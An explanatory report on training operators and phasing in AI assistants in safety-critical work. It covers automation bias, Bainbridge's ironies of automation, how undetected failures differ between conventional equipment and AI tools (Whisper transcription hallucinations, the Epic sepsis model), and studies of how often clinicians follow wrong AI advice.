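# Training operators and phasing in AI assistants in safety-critical work

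## What is an AI assistant in safety-critical work, and what did earlier automation teach about introducing one?

An AI assistant in safety-critical work is a machine-learning tool that gives a trained person advice, alerts, transcripts or drafts while that person stays responsible for the decision. Machine learning means that developers fit the software to many examples instead of writing its rules by hand. The operator is the person who does the task with the tool, such as a doctor, nurse, emergency call-taker, dispatcher or power station control room technician. Hospitals, emergency call centres and industrial plants are introducing these tools. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports from the answers of 740 emergency communications professionals that 42% of the centres that answer 911 calls in the United States are using, piloting or evaluating AI. That figure combines centres that already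 depend on a tool with centres that are only considering one.

In the process industries, *Safety Critical Task Analysis* (2025), guidance from UKOPA, the association of British pipeline operators, defines safety-critical tasks as those in which human performance could start a major accident or fail to mitigate one. Failing to mitigate includes failing to notice a problem, which many AI assistants are meant to help people avoid. Britain's safety regulator expects the most hazardous sites to list their safety-critical tasks, but Henderson's *Task identification for Human Factors Safety Critical Task Analysis* reports that many struggle to do so, and that a site that lists too few may overlook something important. In a hospital or a call centre, the harm usually falls on one person at a time, but the same test works if "major accident" is replaced with "serious injury or death".

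European law instead categorizes AI tools by their purpose. The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, includes systems that classify emergency calls or set dispatch priorities. The European Commission explains that the list also includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity because their failure could put lives at risk. The entry on emergency calls does not mention transcription, though a wrongly transcribed address can delay an ambulance as a wrong priority can.

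During a colonoscopy, for example, a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel to look for polyps, small growths that can turn into cancer. A polyp-detection tool analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp. The doctor decides whether it is one and whether to remove it.

In Delaware County, Pennsylvania, call-takers use a platform called Prepared, which transcribes the call live and drafts a summary of the incident within seconds. Police1's *Smarter, faster, safer*, a trade article friendly to the vendor, quotes the county's communications chief describing the transcript as "real-time quality assurance". Call-takers check what they heard against what they read. In the article's example of a hard call, the caller may have said "alley" or "valley". A transcript is a useful second check there, but it comes from the same bad audio, and it may show one word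 with no sign that the other was possible.

At a plant, sensors on a pump record its vibration and temperature. A maintenance-prediction tool compares the readings with records from pumps that later failed and estimates how long the pump's bearing will last. An engineer then decides whether to stop the pump now or let it run until the next planned shutdown.

### Detecting, recommending, acting

These tools take over different parts of the work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the usual scheme for describing them. It splits any task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from not at all to completely. A tool that detects, like the polyp detector, gathers and analyses information. One that recommends,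 such as software that proposes a priority for an ambulance call, also helps choose what to do. An AI assistant may do either, but it does not carry out the choice. Tools that do may first ask for approval, give the operator a few seconds to object, or act without telling anyone.

The distinction matters because automation, in the words of Parasuraman and colleagues, "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and the change depends on which function is automated. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, an experiment with a simulated control task, found that people benefited most when the machine carried out the actions, as long as the automation worked. When it failed, the same arrangement made their recovery worse. Performance was also significantly worse when person and machine generated options jointly than when either did so alone, a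 less expected result that bears directly on assistants that give advice.

Deriving design rules directly from such results would be rash. In an exchange with the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in real, complex systems. The scheme is more useful as a vocabulary than for making predictions, and it describes only the software, not how people use it. If a dispatcher confirms every proposed priority without reading the call notes, a tool documented as advisory is in effect deciding the priorities.

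### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of what automation does to the people who work beside it is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge starts with an engineer who considers the operator unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the engineer could not work out how to automate, and nobody designed those tasks to form a job. They amount to monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

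Taking over from an automatic controller requires skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few actions and the output settles smoothly, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. This skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching the controller may be a novice again. They will have to take over when something is already wrong and the job requires more skill than usual.

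Knowledge also fades when people don't use it often. Operators learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, so they retain little from classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Manual operators also used to come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, and an operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time.

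Bainbridge thought monitoring was the worse of the two jobs, even though it sounds easier. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can effectively watch a display for no more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Making operators write a log does not solve this, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. The underlying logical difficulty is that the operator must judge whether the computer is doing the job properly, although the plant installed it because it does the job better than the operator. If a computer makes fully specified decisions faster than a person can, and from more variables, nobody can check them as they happen. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

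The irony that matters most for training is that the better the automation, the less often operators step in, and the less practice they have had when they need to. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training people, though buyers generally expect them to need less.

Bainbridge's paper is an argument based on other people's experiments, and not all of it applies to AI assistants. The operator Bainbridge described did nothing for long stretches, whereas a doctor using a polyp detector still steers the camera and looks at every image. The detector takes over only the searching, so any loss of skill ought to be confined to searching. Bainbridge also observed that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice, so a mediocre assistant might preserve skills that an excellent one would not. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues later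 examined case studies from three technology-dependent domains for ironies that had persisted, in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (2012).

A short passage in Bainbridge's 1983 paper fits an AI assistant better than the paper's discussion of control loops does. Bainbridge wrote that people who follow a computer's advice react more slowly and in a less integrated way than people who work out the sequence for themselves, and that they get no practice in thinking. The respondents in Carey's survey would start AI on routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. This is a sensible way to limit risk, because mistakes there tend to do less harm, but on Bainbridge's reasoning it also removes the easy calls on which new call-takers learn the job.

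### Words for what goes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, calls the first a commission error and the second an omission error, and most later work uses these terms. A commission error can involve either failing to check the advice or following it despite evidence against it.

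Skitka's experiment produced both. Eighty students responded to 100 events in a simulated flying task, half of them with a monitoring aid and half without. The aid gave no prompt for six events and a wrong instruction for six others. Skitka had told the students with the aid that it could be wrong but that their gauges were always right. On average, they missed 2.44 of the six unprompted events, against 0.18 for the students who had only the gauges, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. They did so even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%. A low opinion of a tool therefore does not by itself protect people from following it when it is wrong. The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68.

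Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues found the same pattern in a medical task (*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 2017). They asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe for invented patients, each with one dangerous drug on their list. Without alerts, the students prescribed the dangerous drug in 49% of scenarios. A correct alert reduced this to 8%. When the software missed the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one instead, students prescribed the dangerous drug in 78% of scenarios and left out the safe drug in 64%, up from 7% without alerts. A rough calculation from these rates suggests that the alerts would need to be right in about two out of three scenarios to do no net harm. This assumes that withholding a safe drug is as bad as prescribing a dangerous one, and that students would react the same way to a less accurate system. Both assumptions are doubtful. Even so, automation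 bias alone is not a reason to reject a tool, since the students also made many errors without alerts.

The opposite error is under-reliance, which means ignoring or overriding a tool's advice when it is right. The 8% in the study by Lyell and colleagues is an example, since those students saw a correct alert and prescribed the drug anyway. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. An organisation that trains its staff only to distrust a tool may get more under-reliance and lose the benefit it paid for.

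Automation bias and under-reliance concern a single decision. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) defines three terms for what happens to a person over months or years. Deskilling is the loss of a skill the person once had. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work during training. Mis-skilling is learning the tool's errors. A trainee who sees the same wrong reading often enough starts to make it without the tool. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) attributes mis-skilling to wrong or biased output that becomes part of a clinician's later reasoning, which can happen to a senior consultant as well as to a student.

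A refresher course might restore a skill that has faded, but not one that never formed, and a person who has learned an error has no reason to take the course. It is not yet clear how common these problems are. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) finds little empirical evidence so far of widespread deskilling among doctors, although a 2025 Polish study of colonoscopy gave cause for concern.

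### What autopilots and alarms did not prepare anyone for

AI assistants differ from alarms and autopilots in ways that change the operator's job. An engineer can test a high-pressure alarm by raising the pressure in a test rig and checking that the alarm sounds at its set point. An autopilot is far more complicated, but its makers can still state what it should do with a given heading and altitude.

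AI assistants handle language and judgement. A summary of an emergency call or a draft discharge letter has no single correct version to compare it with, a point that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes about generative AI in general. The operator has to judge whether the text is faithful and whether it omits anything important, and fluent text gives few clues. CBS News' *AI-powered 911 technology changing emergency response across metro Atlanta* describes a platform that translates calls for dispatchers, but a dispatcher who needs the translation cannot check it. Asking the tool to explain itself may not help much either, because, as Greengrass points out, somebody has to verify the explanation too.

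Vendors can also replace an AI assistant's underlying model in an update, and the new version may do better on average but fail on different cases. Operators who have used a tool for a year usually have some sense of when to doubt it, such as when it hears a certain accent or flags bubbles as polyps. After an update, that sense may be out of date, even if the screen looks the same.

AI assistants also lack a complete specification. Nobody can list every image that contains a polyp or every correct transcript of a panicked caller, so developers turned to learning from examples, and testing can cover only a sample of cases. Mitchell and colleagues make this point most strongly about AI agents, systems that carry out many steps by themselves, because developers cannot list all the possible sequences of actions and failures in advance. The problem is milder for a tool that only draws boxes on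 images, but it is one reason such a tool's failures can be so hard to see.

This changes Bainbridge's logical difficulty but does not remove it. Bainbridge's operator could not check the computer because it followed its rules too fast and too well. The operator of an AI assistant is in some ways better placed, because a call-taker can replay the audio and a doctor can look again at the fold of bowel, and either may be right where the tool is wrong. But the operator has no rule to check the tool against and must rely on trained judgement, which develops with practice and declines with disuse.

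Mitchell and colleagues worry that "oversight degrades the overseer". Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from office work and programming, so how strong the effect is in a hospital or a control room remains an empirical question. The practical problem exists however strong the effect is, because organisations that introduce an AI assistant nearly always name the operator as the safeguard against its errors. They therefore rely on a skill that daily work with the tool may erode, and that their newest staff may never have had the chance to acquire.

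## How do failures of AI tools differ in visibility from failures of conventional equipment?

Engineers classify the failures of safety equipment by their effect and by whether anything reveals them. The usual reference is IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. For example, a pressure switch may be installed to shut down a boiler when the pressure gets too high. A failure that shuts the boiler down for no reason is called safe, although it costs the plant money, while one that would stop the switch from acting during a real overpressure is called dangerous. Either kind is detected if the equipment's own checks pick it up, and undetected otherwise. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* lists the four resulting classes. Engineers worry most about dangerous undetected failures. These are hidden failures, meaning that they give no signal and work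 goes on as if the equipment were sound.

Manufacturers of conventional equipment use self-diagnosis to reduce the number of undetected failures. According to a safety assessment that Emerson publishes for one of its pressure transmitters, the device sends its output to a preset high or low failure state when it detects an internal fault. Such a transmitter normally signals pressure as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps, so a current outside that range indicates a fault.

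Proof tests find many of the failures that self-diagnosis misses. At fixed intervals, a technician checks whether the equipment performs its function and repairs it if it doesn't. The 61508 Association's *Effects of Proof Testing* (2024) also counts residual failures, which neither the diagnostics nor the proof test reveals.

### The proof-test calculation

Suppose a device develops dangerous undetected failures at a constant rate λ, and technicians test it every T hours. Just after a test, the probability that it has failed is zero. After t hours the probability is close to λt, as long as that number is small. It climbs in a straight line until the next test, when the technicians find the device working or repair it, and then it drops back to zero. Plotted over several years, this makes a saw-tooth, and the average height of a tooth is half its peak:

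average probability of failure on demand = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

"On demand" means when the plant needs the device. With a failure rate of 0.000001 per hour and a yearly test (every 8,760 hours), the probability of failure on demand is 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.00438, or about 0.44%. The device would therefore not work in about one in 228 emergencies. It fails only once in 114 years on average, but a failure stays hidden for an average of six months. Testing every three months would cut the probability to 0.11%.

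The result is only as accurate as the failure rate used to calculate it. According to The 61508 Association, rates for similar components can differ from the norm by a factor of three either way, so the true figure could be between about 0.15% and 1.3%.

A test also has to exercise the part that fails. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, describes a hypothetical shut-off valve that the plant can test fully only every four years. With that test alone, the valve's average probability of failure on demand is 3.2%. Moving the valve part of the way every three months reveals a stuck valve or a faulty solenoid, which lowers the probability to 1.5%. Doing this every hour would lower it only to 1.4%, because the remaining failures stay hidden until the full test. *Understanding SIL, Cpt and PFDavg* explains this limit in terms of coverage. A test with 70% coverage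 finds 70% of the hidden failures, and the rest accumulate.

### Why it does not carry over to AI

The rate λ describes random hardware failures, such as a broken spring or a burned-out circuit. An AI assistant's errors depend on the input. A polyp detector that misses a certain kind of flat polyp today would also have missed it on the day the hospital installed the detector. This error does not become more likely as time passes since the last test, and testing alone does not remove it.

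HSE also limits the formula to equipment that is needed no more than about once a year, because the test is meant to reveal a fault before the equipment is needed in an emergency. An AI assistant may be used for every patient or call, so operators may have relied on its faulty behaviour hundreds of times before anyone schedules a test.

Ordinary software does not fit the formula either. IEC 61508 treats software faults as systematic, meaning that the same conditions trigger them every time, and it requires disciplined development instead of a failure rate. With machine learning, nobody can write down the conditions that trigger a fault.

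Testers can still measure how often an AI tool is wrong. If it handles 3,000 randomly chosen cases without an error, its true error rate is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. That limit applies only to cases drawn from the same mix. If all 3,000 were calls from calm adults, the tool's error rate for children is still unknown, and, in the terms of HSE's valve, some of its failure modes have never been tested.

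An AI tool can run normally while it gives a plausible wrong answer, leaves something out, loses accuracy as cases change, works less well for one group than another, behaves differently after an update, or repeats the same error at every site that uses it. Speech transcription and sepsis prediction have well-documented examples of all six failures.

### Wrong text that reads well

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested Whisper, a speech-recognition model from OpenAI, on 13,140 short interview recordings. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers ran the recordings through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May, then checked by hand the transcripts that differed between runs and were longer than what the speaker had said. In 187 recordings, or 1.4%, Whisper had invented phrases or whole sentences, an error called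 hallucination. The true figure is probably higher, because the method could not catch inventions that were identical in both runs.

Of the 312 transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something the researchers judged harmful, such as violence, a false name or a made-up health condition. One speaker, describing a picture, said someone had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat. Whisper transcribed that correctly, then added a sentence about a blood-soaked stroller. A similar addition to the transcript of an emergency call could change what a dispatcher sends.

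The rest of the transcript was often highly accurate, which makes the invented part harder to doubt. Koenecke and colleagues point out that a reader who sees "orchestra violence" can guess that the speaker said "violins". An invented sentence contains no such clue. Word error rate, the standard measure of speech recognition, does not distinguish misheard words from invented ones, so a buyer who uses it to compare tools may learn nothing about how often they invent text.

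Koenecke and colleagues ran the same 187 recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies and found no comparable invented text. They concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. However, they had selected those recordings because Whisper failed on them, which favoured the other services. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), standard speech models from other developers produced text for at least a quarter of the noise recordings, for which the correct transcript is empty.

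Whisper does badly on recordings without speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which a later version, large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of such recordings. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured 86.88% for the same version on their own test set. The gap suggests that the choice of recordings matters a lot. Both figures are more relevant to an open line on which nobody speaks, and neither is an error rate for ordinary calls, which consist mostly of speech.

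AI scribes, which draft a medical note from a recorded consultation, can introduce errors when they summarise as well as when they transcribe. The Canadian province of Ontario tested scribes from 20 vendors on simulated consultations. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) reports that nine fabricated information, such as a therapy referral or a blood test that nobody had mentioned, and 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed. All 20 had at least one problem, according to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), which notes that the results apply to tools in use through summer 2025. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) records that the province still approved the vendors.

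The evaluators could identify these errors because they could compare each note with what the actors had said in the simulated conversations. A doctor who reviews a draft at the end of a busy clinic has only their memory of the consultation to check it against, unless they replay the recording.

### Alerts that never come

An omission can be harder to notice than a wrong answer because nothing appears on the screen to question. The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known case. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs, and early treatment improves survival. Epic, which sells electronic medical records software, released the tool in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. It calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes, and a hospital can set it to alert staff when the score passes a threshold.

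*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. At a threshold of 6, the tool missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis (67%), while flagging 18% of all hospitalisations. These figures imply that only about one in eight flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis. The tool identified just 183 patients with sepsis to whom doctors had not given timely antibiotics, the patients an alert could have helped most.

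Nurses could see the false alerts but not the two-thirds of cases that the tool missed, because a patient without an alert looked the same on the screen whether the tool was right or wrong. Researchers found the missed cases only by comparing thousands of stored scores with later diagnoses.

The same study measured the tool's area under the curve, or AUC, at 0.63. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Epic had reported much better performance, and one reason was a disagreement about ground truth. Ground truth is the correct answer for a case, and someone has to establish it independently of the tool. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says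 that this definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful, though Epic's analysis was not wrong.

A later study of 77,000 patients found another reason the tool could look better than it was. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the tool ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the tool's scores reflected tests and treatments that doctors had ordered because they already suspected sepsis.

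Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems and found an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. The new version outperformed the first at every site. Its correct predictions typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians had recognised the illness. However, when the researchers set it to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

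The second version of Epic's sepsis model still has some gaps by design. It cannot give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases fell into that gap, depending on the site. In August 2025, Epic counted more than 100 organisations still using the first version.

The 2026 study also acknowledges a limitation in how it identified sepsis. It counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both cultures and antibiotics. If the tool and the doctors both missed a case, the study recorded the patient as not having sepsis and counted the lack of an alert as correct.

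### Drift, updates and uneven accuracy

Drift is a change in a tool's accuracy over time caused by changes in the cases, the data or the working practice. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) followed the first Epic model as COVID-19 arrived. Between the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 9% to 21%. The number of alerts per day rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained.

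The study did not measure accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker on average, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. The nurses noticed the change because the tool produced more alerts. If the same shift in patients had led to fewer alerts, they would have had less to complain about. In Becker's Hospital Review's *AI brings new risk to clinical decision support tools, quality leader warns*, Gena Lawday, the chief quality officer of a group of community hospitals in Virginia, warns of that kind of gradual decline and says most organisations may have nobody responsible for watching for it. Statistical monitoring can reveal drift, but only if someone collects the correct answers to compare with the tool's output.

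A good average can also hide poor results for one group. Koenecke and colleagues found that Whisper invented text in 1.7% of recordings from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of recordings from other speakers. When they matched the two groups for age, education and other characteristics, the gap widened slightly, to 1.8% against 1.1%. Pauses may explain part of the gap. Non-speech made up 41% of the recordings from speakers with aphasia and 15% of the rest, and Whisper was more likely to invent text in recordings with a larger share of non-speech. The researchers expect similar problems for very elderly people and people speaking a second language. Emergency callers who are struggling to breathe may also leave long pauses, though the study did not include such callers.

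The sepsis model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Outside tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, which *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* describes as ranging from worse than chance to strong. A hospital that relied on a published result from elsewhere could therefore have been badly misled. The second version also needs different settings at different sites. To catch 60% of cases, one health system had to set the threshold at 14 and another at 37.

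Updates can suddenly change a tool's behaviour. In December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 recordings that had led to invented text, and only 12 did so again. They attribute the improvement to an update in late November. In a random sample of 250 recordings, they also found one new case of invented text.

The same AI error can also appear in many places at once. Pressure switches of the same type usually wear out at different times, but every copy of an AI model makes the same kinds of mistake from the start. Different products may also share these mistakes. Developers trained other speech models, including Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper, on transcripts that Whisper had produced, and *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) warns that Whisper's defects spread beyond it. A call centre that changes vendors may therefore buy a product with the same weakness.

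### Conventional equipment hides failures too

Conventional equipment can also fail without anyone noticing, and engineers have a category for dangerous undetected failures. At the Buncefield oil depot in England in December 2005, a gauge stuck while a pipeline was filling a tank with petrol, so the control room display showed a steady level. A separate switch that should have stopped the flow also failed. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded.

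Conventional software can also fail in ways that operators don't recognize, with severe consequences. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, an operator who had quickly corrected a typing mistake triggered a software fault. The screen showed an obscure code, "Malfunction 54", and a dose far below the prescribed one, so the operator told the machine to continue. The failure resembled that of an AI assistant more than that of a worn valve, in that the output was plausible but wrong, the error depended on the input, and every machine had the same fault.

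Some AI failures are obvious. During an outage the screen is blank, and Whisper sometimes repeats a phrase over and over or switches to Chinese in the middle of an English interview. AI tools also usually leave records. The Michigan researchers could evaluate the sepsis model on 77,000 patients because the hospital had stored its scores, whereas a valve stuck for six months leaves no such history. An AI tool's failures may be easier to study over thousands of cases than a valve's, even though the operator cannot see them in an individual case.

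Self-diagnosis may also be possible for AI. Aparin and colleagues found that Whisper's internal signals differ measurably when it is inventing text. By adjusting those signals, they cut the rate of invented text on recordings without speech from 86.88% to 27.33%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) took a simpler approach, compiling a list of the most common invented phrases so that software could remove them. Such a list can catch "thanks for watching" but not an invented street name.

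A wrong output from an AI assistant usually carries no sign of its error, whereas the Therac-25 at least displayed a malfunction code, though a useless one. The correct answer also tends to become available late or never for AI assistants, although the timing depends on the task. In Tyler, by contrast, the hospital's physicist and the operator eventually reproduced the Therac-25's fault by quickly repeating the same keystrokes, and everyone could agree on what the machine should have done.

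| AI assistant | What would show whether it was right | When that becomes available |
|---|---|---|
| Call transcription | The recording, or the caller | Within seconds, if someone replays it or asks |
| Sepsis alert | The course of the illness, judged by disputed criteria | Hours or days later, and less clearly if early treatment worked |
| Polyp detector | Another examination of the same stretch of bowel | Months or years later, or never |
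| Bearing-life prediction | Running the bearing until it fails | Never, if the engineer replaces it first |

In the last case, following the advice removes the evidence needed to check it. An inspection of the old bearing may show some wear, but not how many more weeks it would have run.

### An independent signal

Checking an AI tool's output more closely may not help if the error isn't visible in it. A careful reader can catch a contradiction or an impossible dose in a draft note, but not an invented blood test that would have been reasonable to order, because the information they need is not in the text. Fortune (2025) describes a case in Britain's National Health Service in which an AI tool's false diagnoses ended up in a patient's record, although the rules for such tools required a clinician to review the output first.

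Operators therefore need a signal from another source. A call-taker can read the address back to the caller. A nurse can check the breathing, skin colour and blood pressure of a patient with a low sepsis score. A plant engineer can put a hand on the pump or read a separate sensor. Guidance on industrial AI from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, recommends training staff to do this. At Buncefield, the flow into the tank was such a signal, since the level could not stay steady while petrol was still arriving.

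Patients can also catch AI scribes' errors, because they know what they said. Healthwatch England, which represents patients, began its research after patients reported that scribes were causing errors in their records, according to its report *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that Healthwatch England went on to find scribes making both kinds of error.

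The signal has to be independent, as an example from reliability engineering shows. Take two of the devices from the earlier calculation, where either one can do the job and technicians test both once a year. If their failures are independent, the average probability that both have failed is λ²T²/3, or about 0.0026%. If a tenth of the failures affect both devices at once, the probability rises to about 0.046%, nearly 18 times as high, and almost all of it comes from the shared failures. The reasoning about shared causes also applies to AI tools, although the formula does not, so a second transcription tool trained on Whisper's output is a poor check on Whisper.

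An AI tool's output can also depend on the operator's own actions. If a doctor orders a blood culture and the sepsis score then rises, evidence from Michigan suggests that the score may reflect the doctor's own suspicion, though it may look like a second opinion.

People don't always use an independent signal when they have one. Skitka's students followed the aid even when their own gauges contradicted it. Checking also takes time, which is often what the organisation bought the tool to save, so a call centre might require staff to check only the address in a transcript. Omissions are harder to catch this way because there is no output to prompt a check. To find the sepsis cases that a tool misses, nurses have to keep up their routine observations of the patients it has not flagged.

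## How often do operators accept wrong AI advice or reject right advice?

Whether an operator improves on an AI assistant depends on the share of its wrong advice they accept and the share of its right advice they reject. A useful assistant is right most of the time, so operators get many more chances to reject right advice than to accept wrong advice.

Suppose a tool is right in 90% of cases. The operator follows 95% of its right advice, catches 40% of its wrong advice, and always finds the right answer after catching an error. Out of 1,000 cases, the tool is right in 900, and the operator accepts 855 of those answers and replaces the other 45 with wrong ones. The tool is wrong in the remaining 100 cases, and the operator corrects 40 of them. Together they are right in 895 cases, or 89.5%, which is slightly worse than the tool alone.

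More generally, if the tool is right with probability p, and the operator follows right advice at rate f and catches wrong advice at rate c, then:

accuracy of operator and tool together = pf + (1 − p)c

The operator improves on the tool only if (1 − p)c is larger than p(1 − f). If the tool is right 90% of the time, the operator has to catch wrong advice at more than nine times the rate at which they reject right advice. If it is right 99% of the time, the ratio has to be more than 99.

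| Tool alone | Right advice followed | Wrong advice caught | Operator and tool together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 40% | 89.5% |
| 90% | 95% | 60% | 91.5% |
| 90% | 99% | 40% | 93.1% |
| 80% | 95% | 40% | 84.0% |
| 99% | 95% | 40% | 94.5% |

The operator behaves the same way in the first and last rows. The pair's result is five points better in the last row because the tool is better, but the operator lowers that result by 4.5 points, compared with half a point in the first row.

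Comparing the pair with the tool alone can mislead, though. If the operator would be right in only 80% of cases without the tool, 89.5% is a large improvement. Few hospitals or call centres would let the tool decide alone anyway. Some errors also do more harm than others. If the 40 corrections are missed tumours and the 45 spoiled answers are unnecessary follow-up scans, most patients would want the operator to keep checking. The example also assumes that operators who reject wrong advice then find the right answer, but a doctor may see that a suggested diagnosis is wrong without knowing the right one.

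Researchers measure the two rates in different ways. The simplest is to compare the operator's final answer with the correct one, but this attributes to the tool mistakes the operator would have made anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a stricter method that records the operator's first answer, then the advice, then the final answer. Over-reliance means that the operator was right at first but changed their answer after seeing wrong advice. The opposite error means that the operator was wrong at first and kept their answer despite seeing right advice. If the first answer and the advice agree, researchers can't tell whether the operator relied on the tool. Because methods differ, percentages from different studies are often not comparable.

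### Following wrong advice

A trial in Pakistan tested this with a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written patient cases. They were free to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual references. Half of the physicians could see the unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

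Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the group given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. The gap was 11.6 percentage points before statistical adjustment and 14.0 after it, with a 95% confidence interval in the preprint of 8.3 to 19.7. The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the group with planted errors.

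These averages understate the effect of wrong advice, because half of the vignettes in the second group contained no error. If the two groups did equally well on those, the second group's first-choice diagnosis was right in about 62% of the cases with a planted error. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians may never have seen the errors.

All the physicians in the trial had access to ChatGPT and had taken the course, so the results do not show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice or whether the course helped. They do show that flawed advice can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training. A separate trial would have to test whether a warning cue beside doubtful advice helps.

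An older experiment found a much larger effect among specialists reading images. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

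| Radiologists | Right category when the suggestion was right | Right category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but the very experienced radiologists still chose the wrong category for more than half of the mammograms with a wrong AI suggestion. They had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious the image was.

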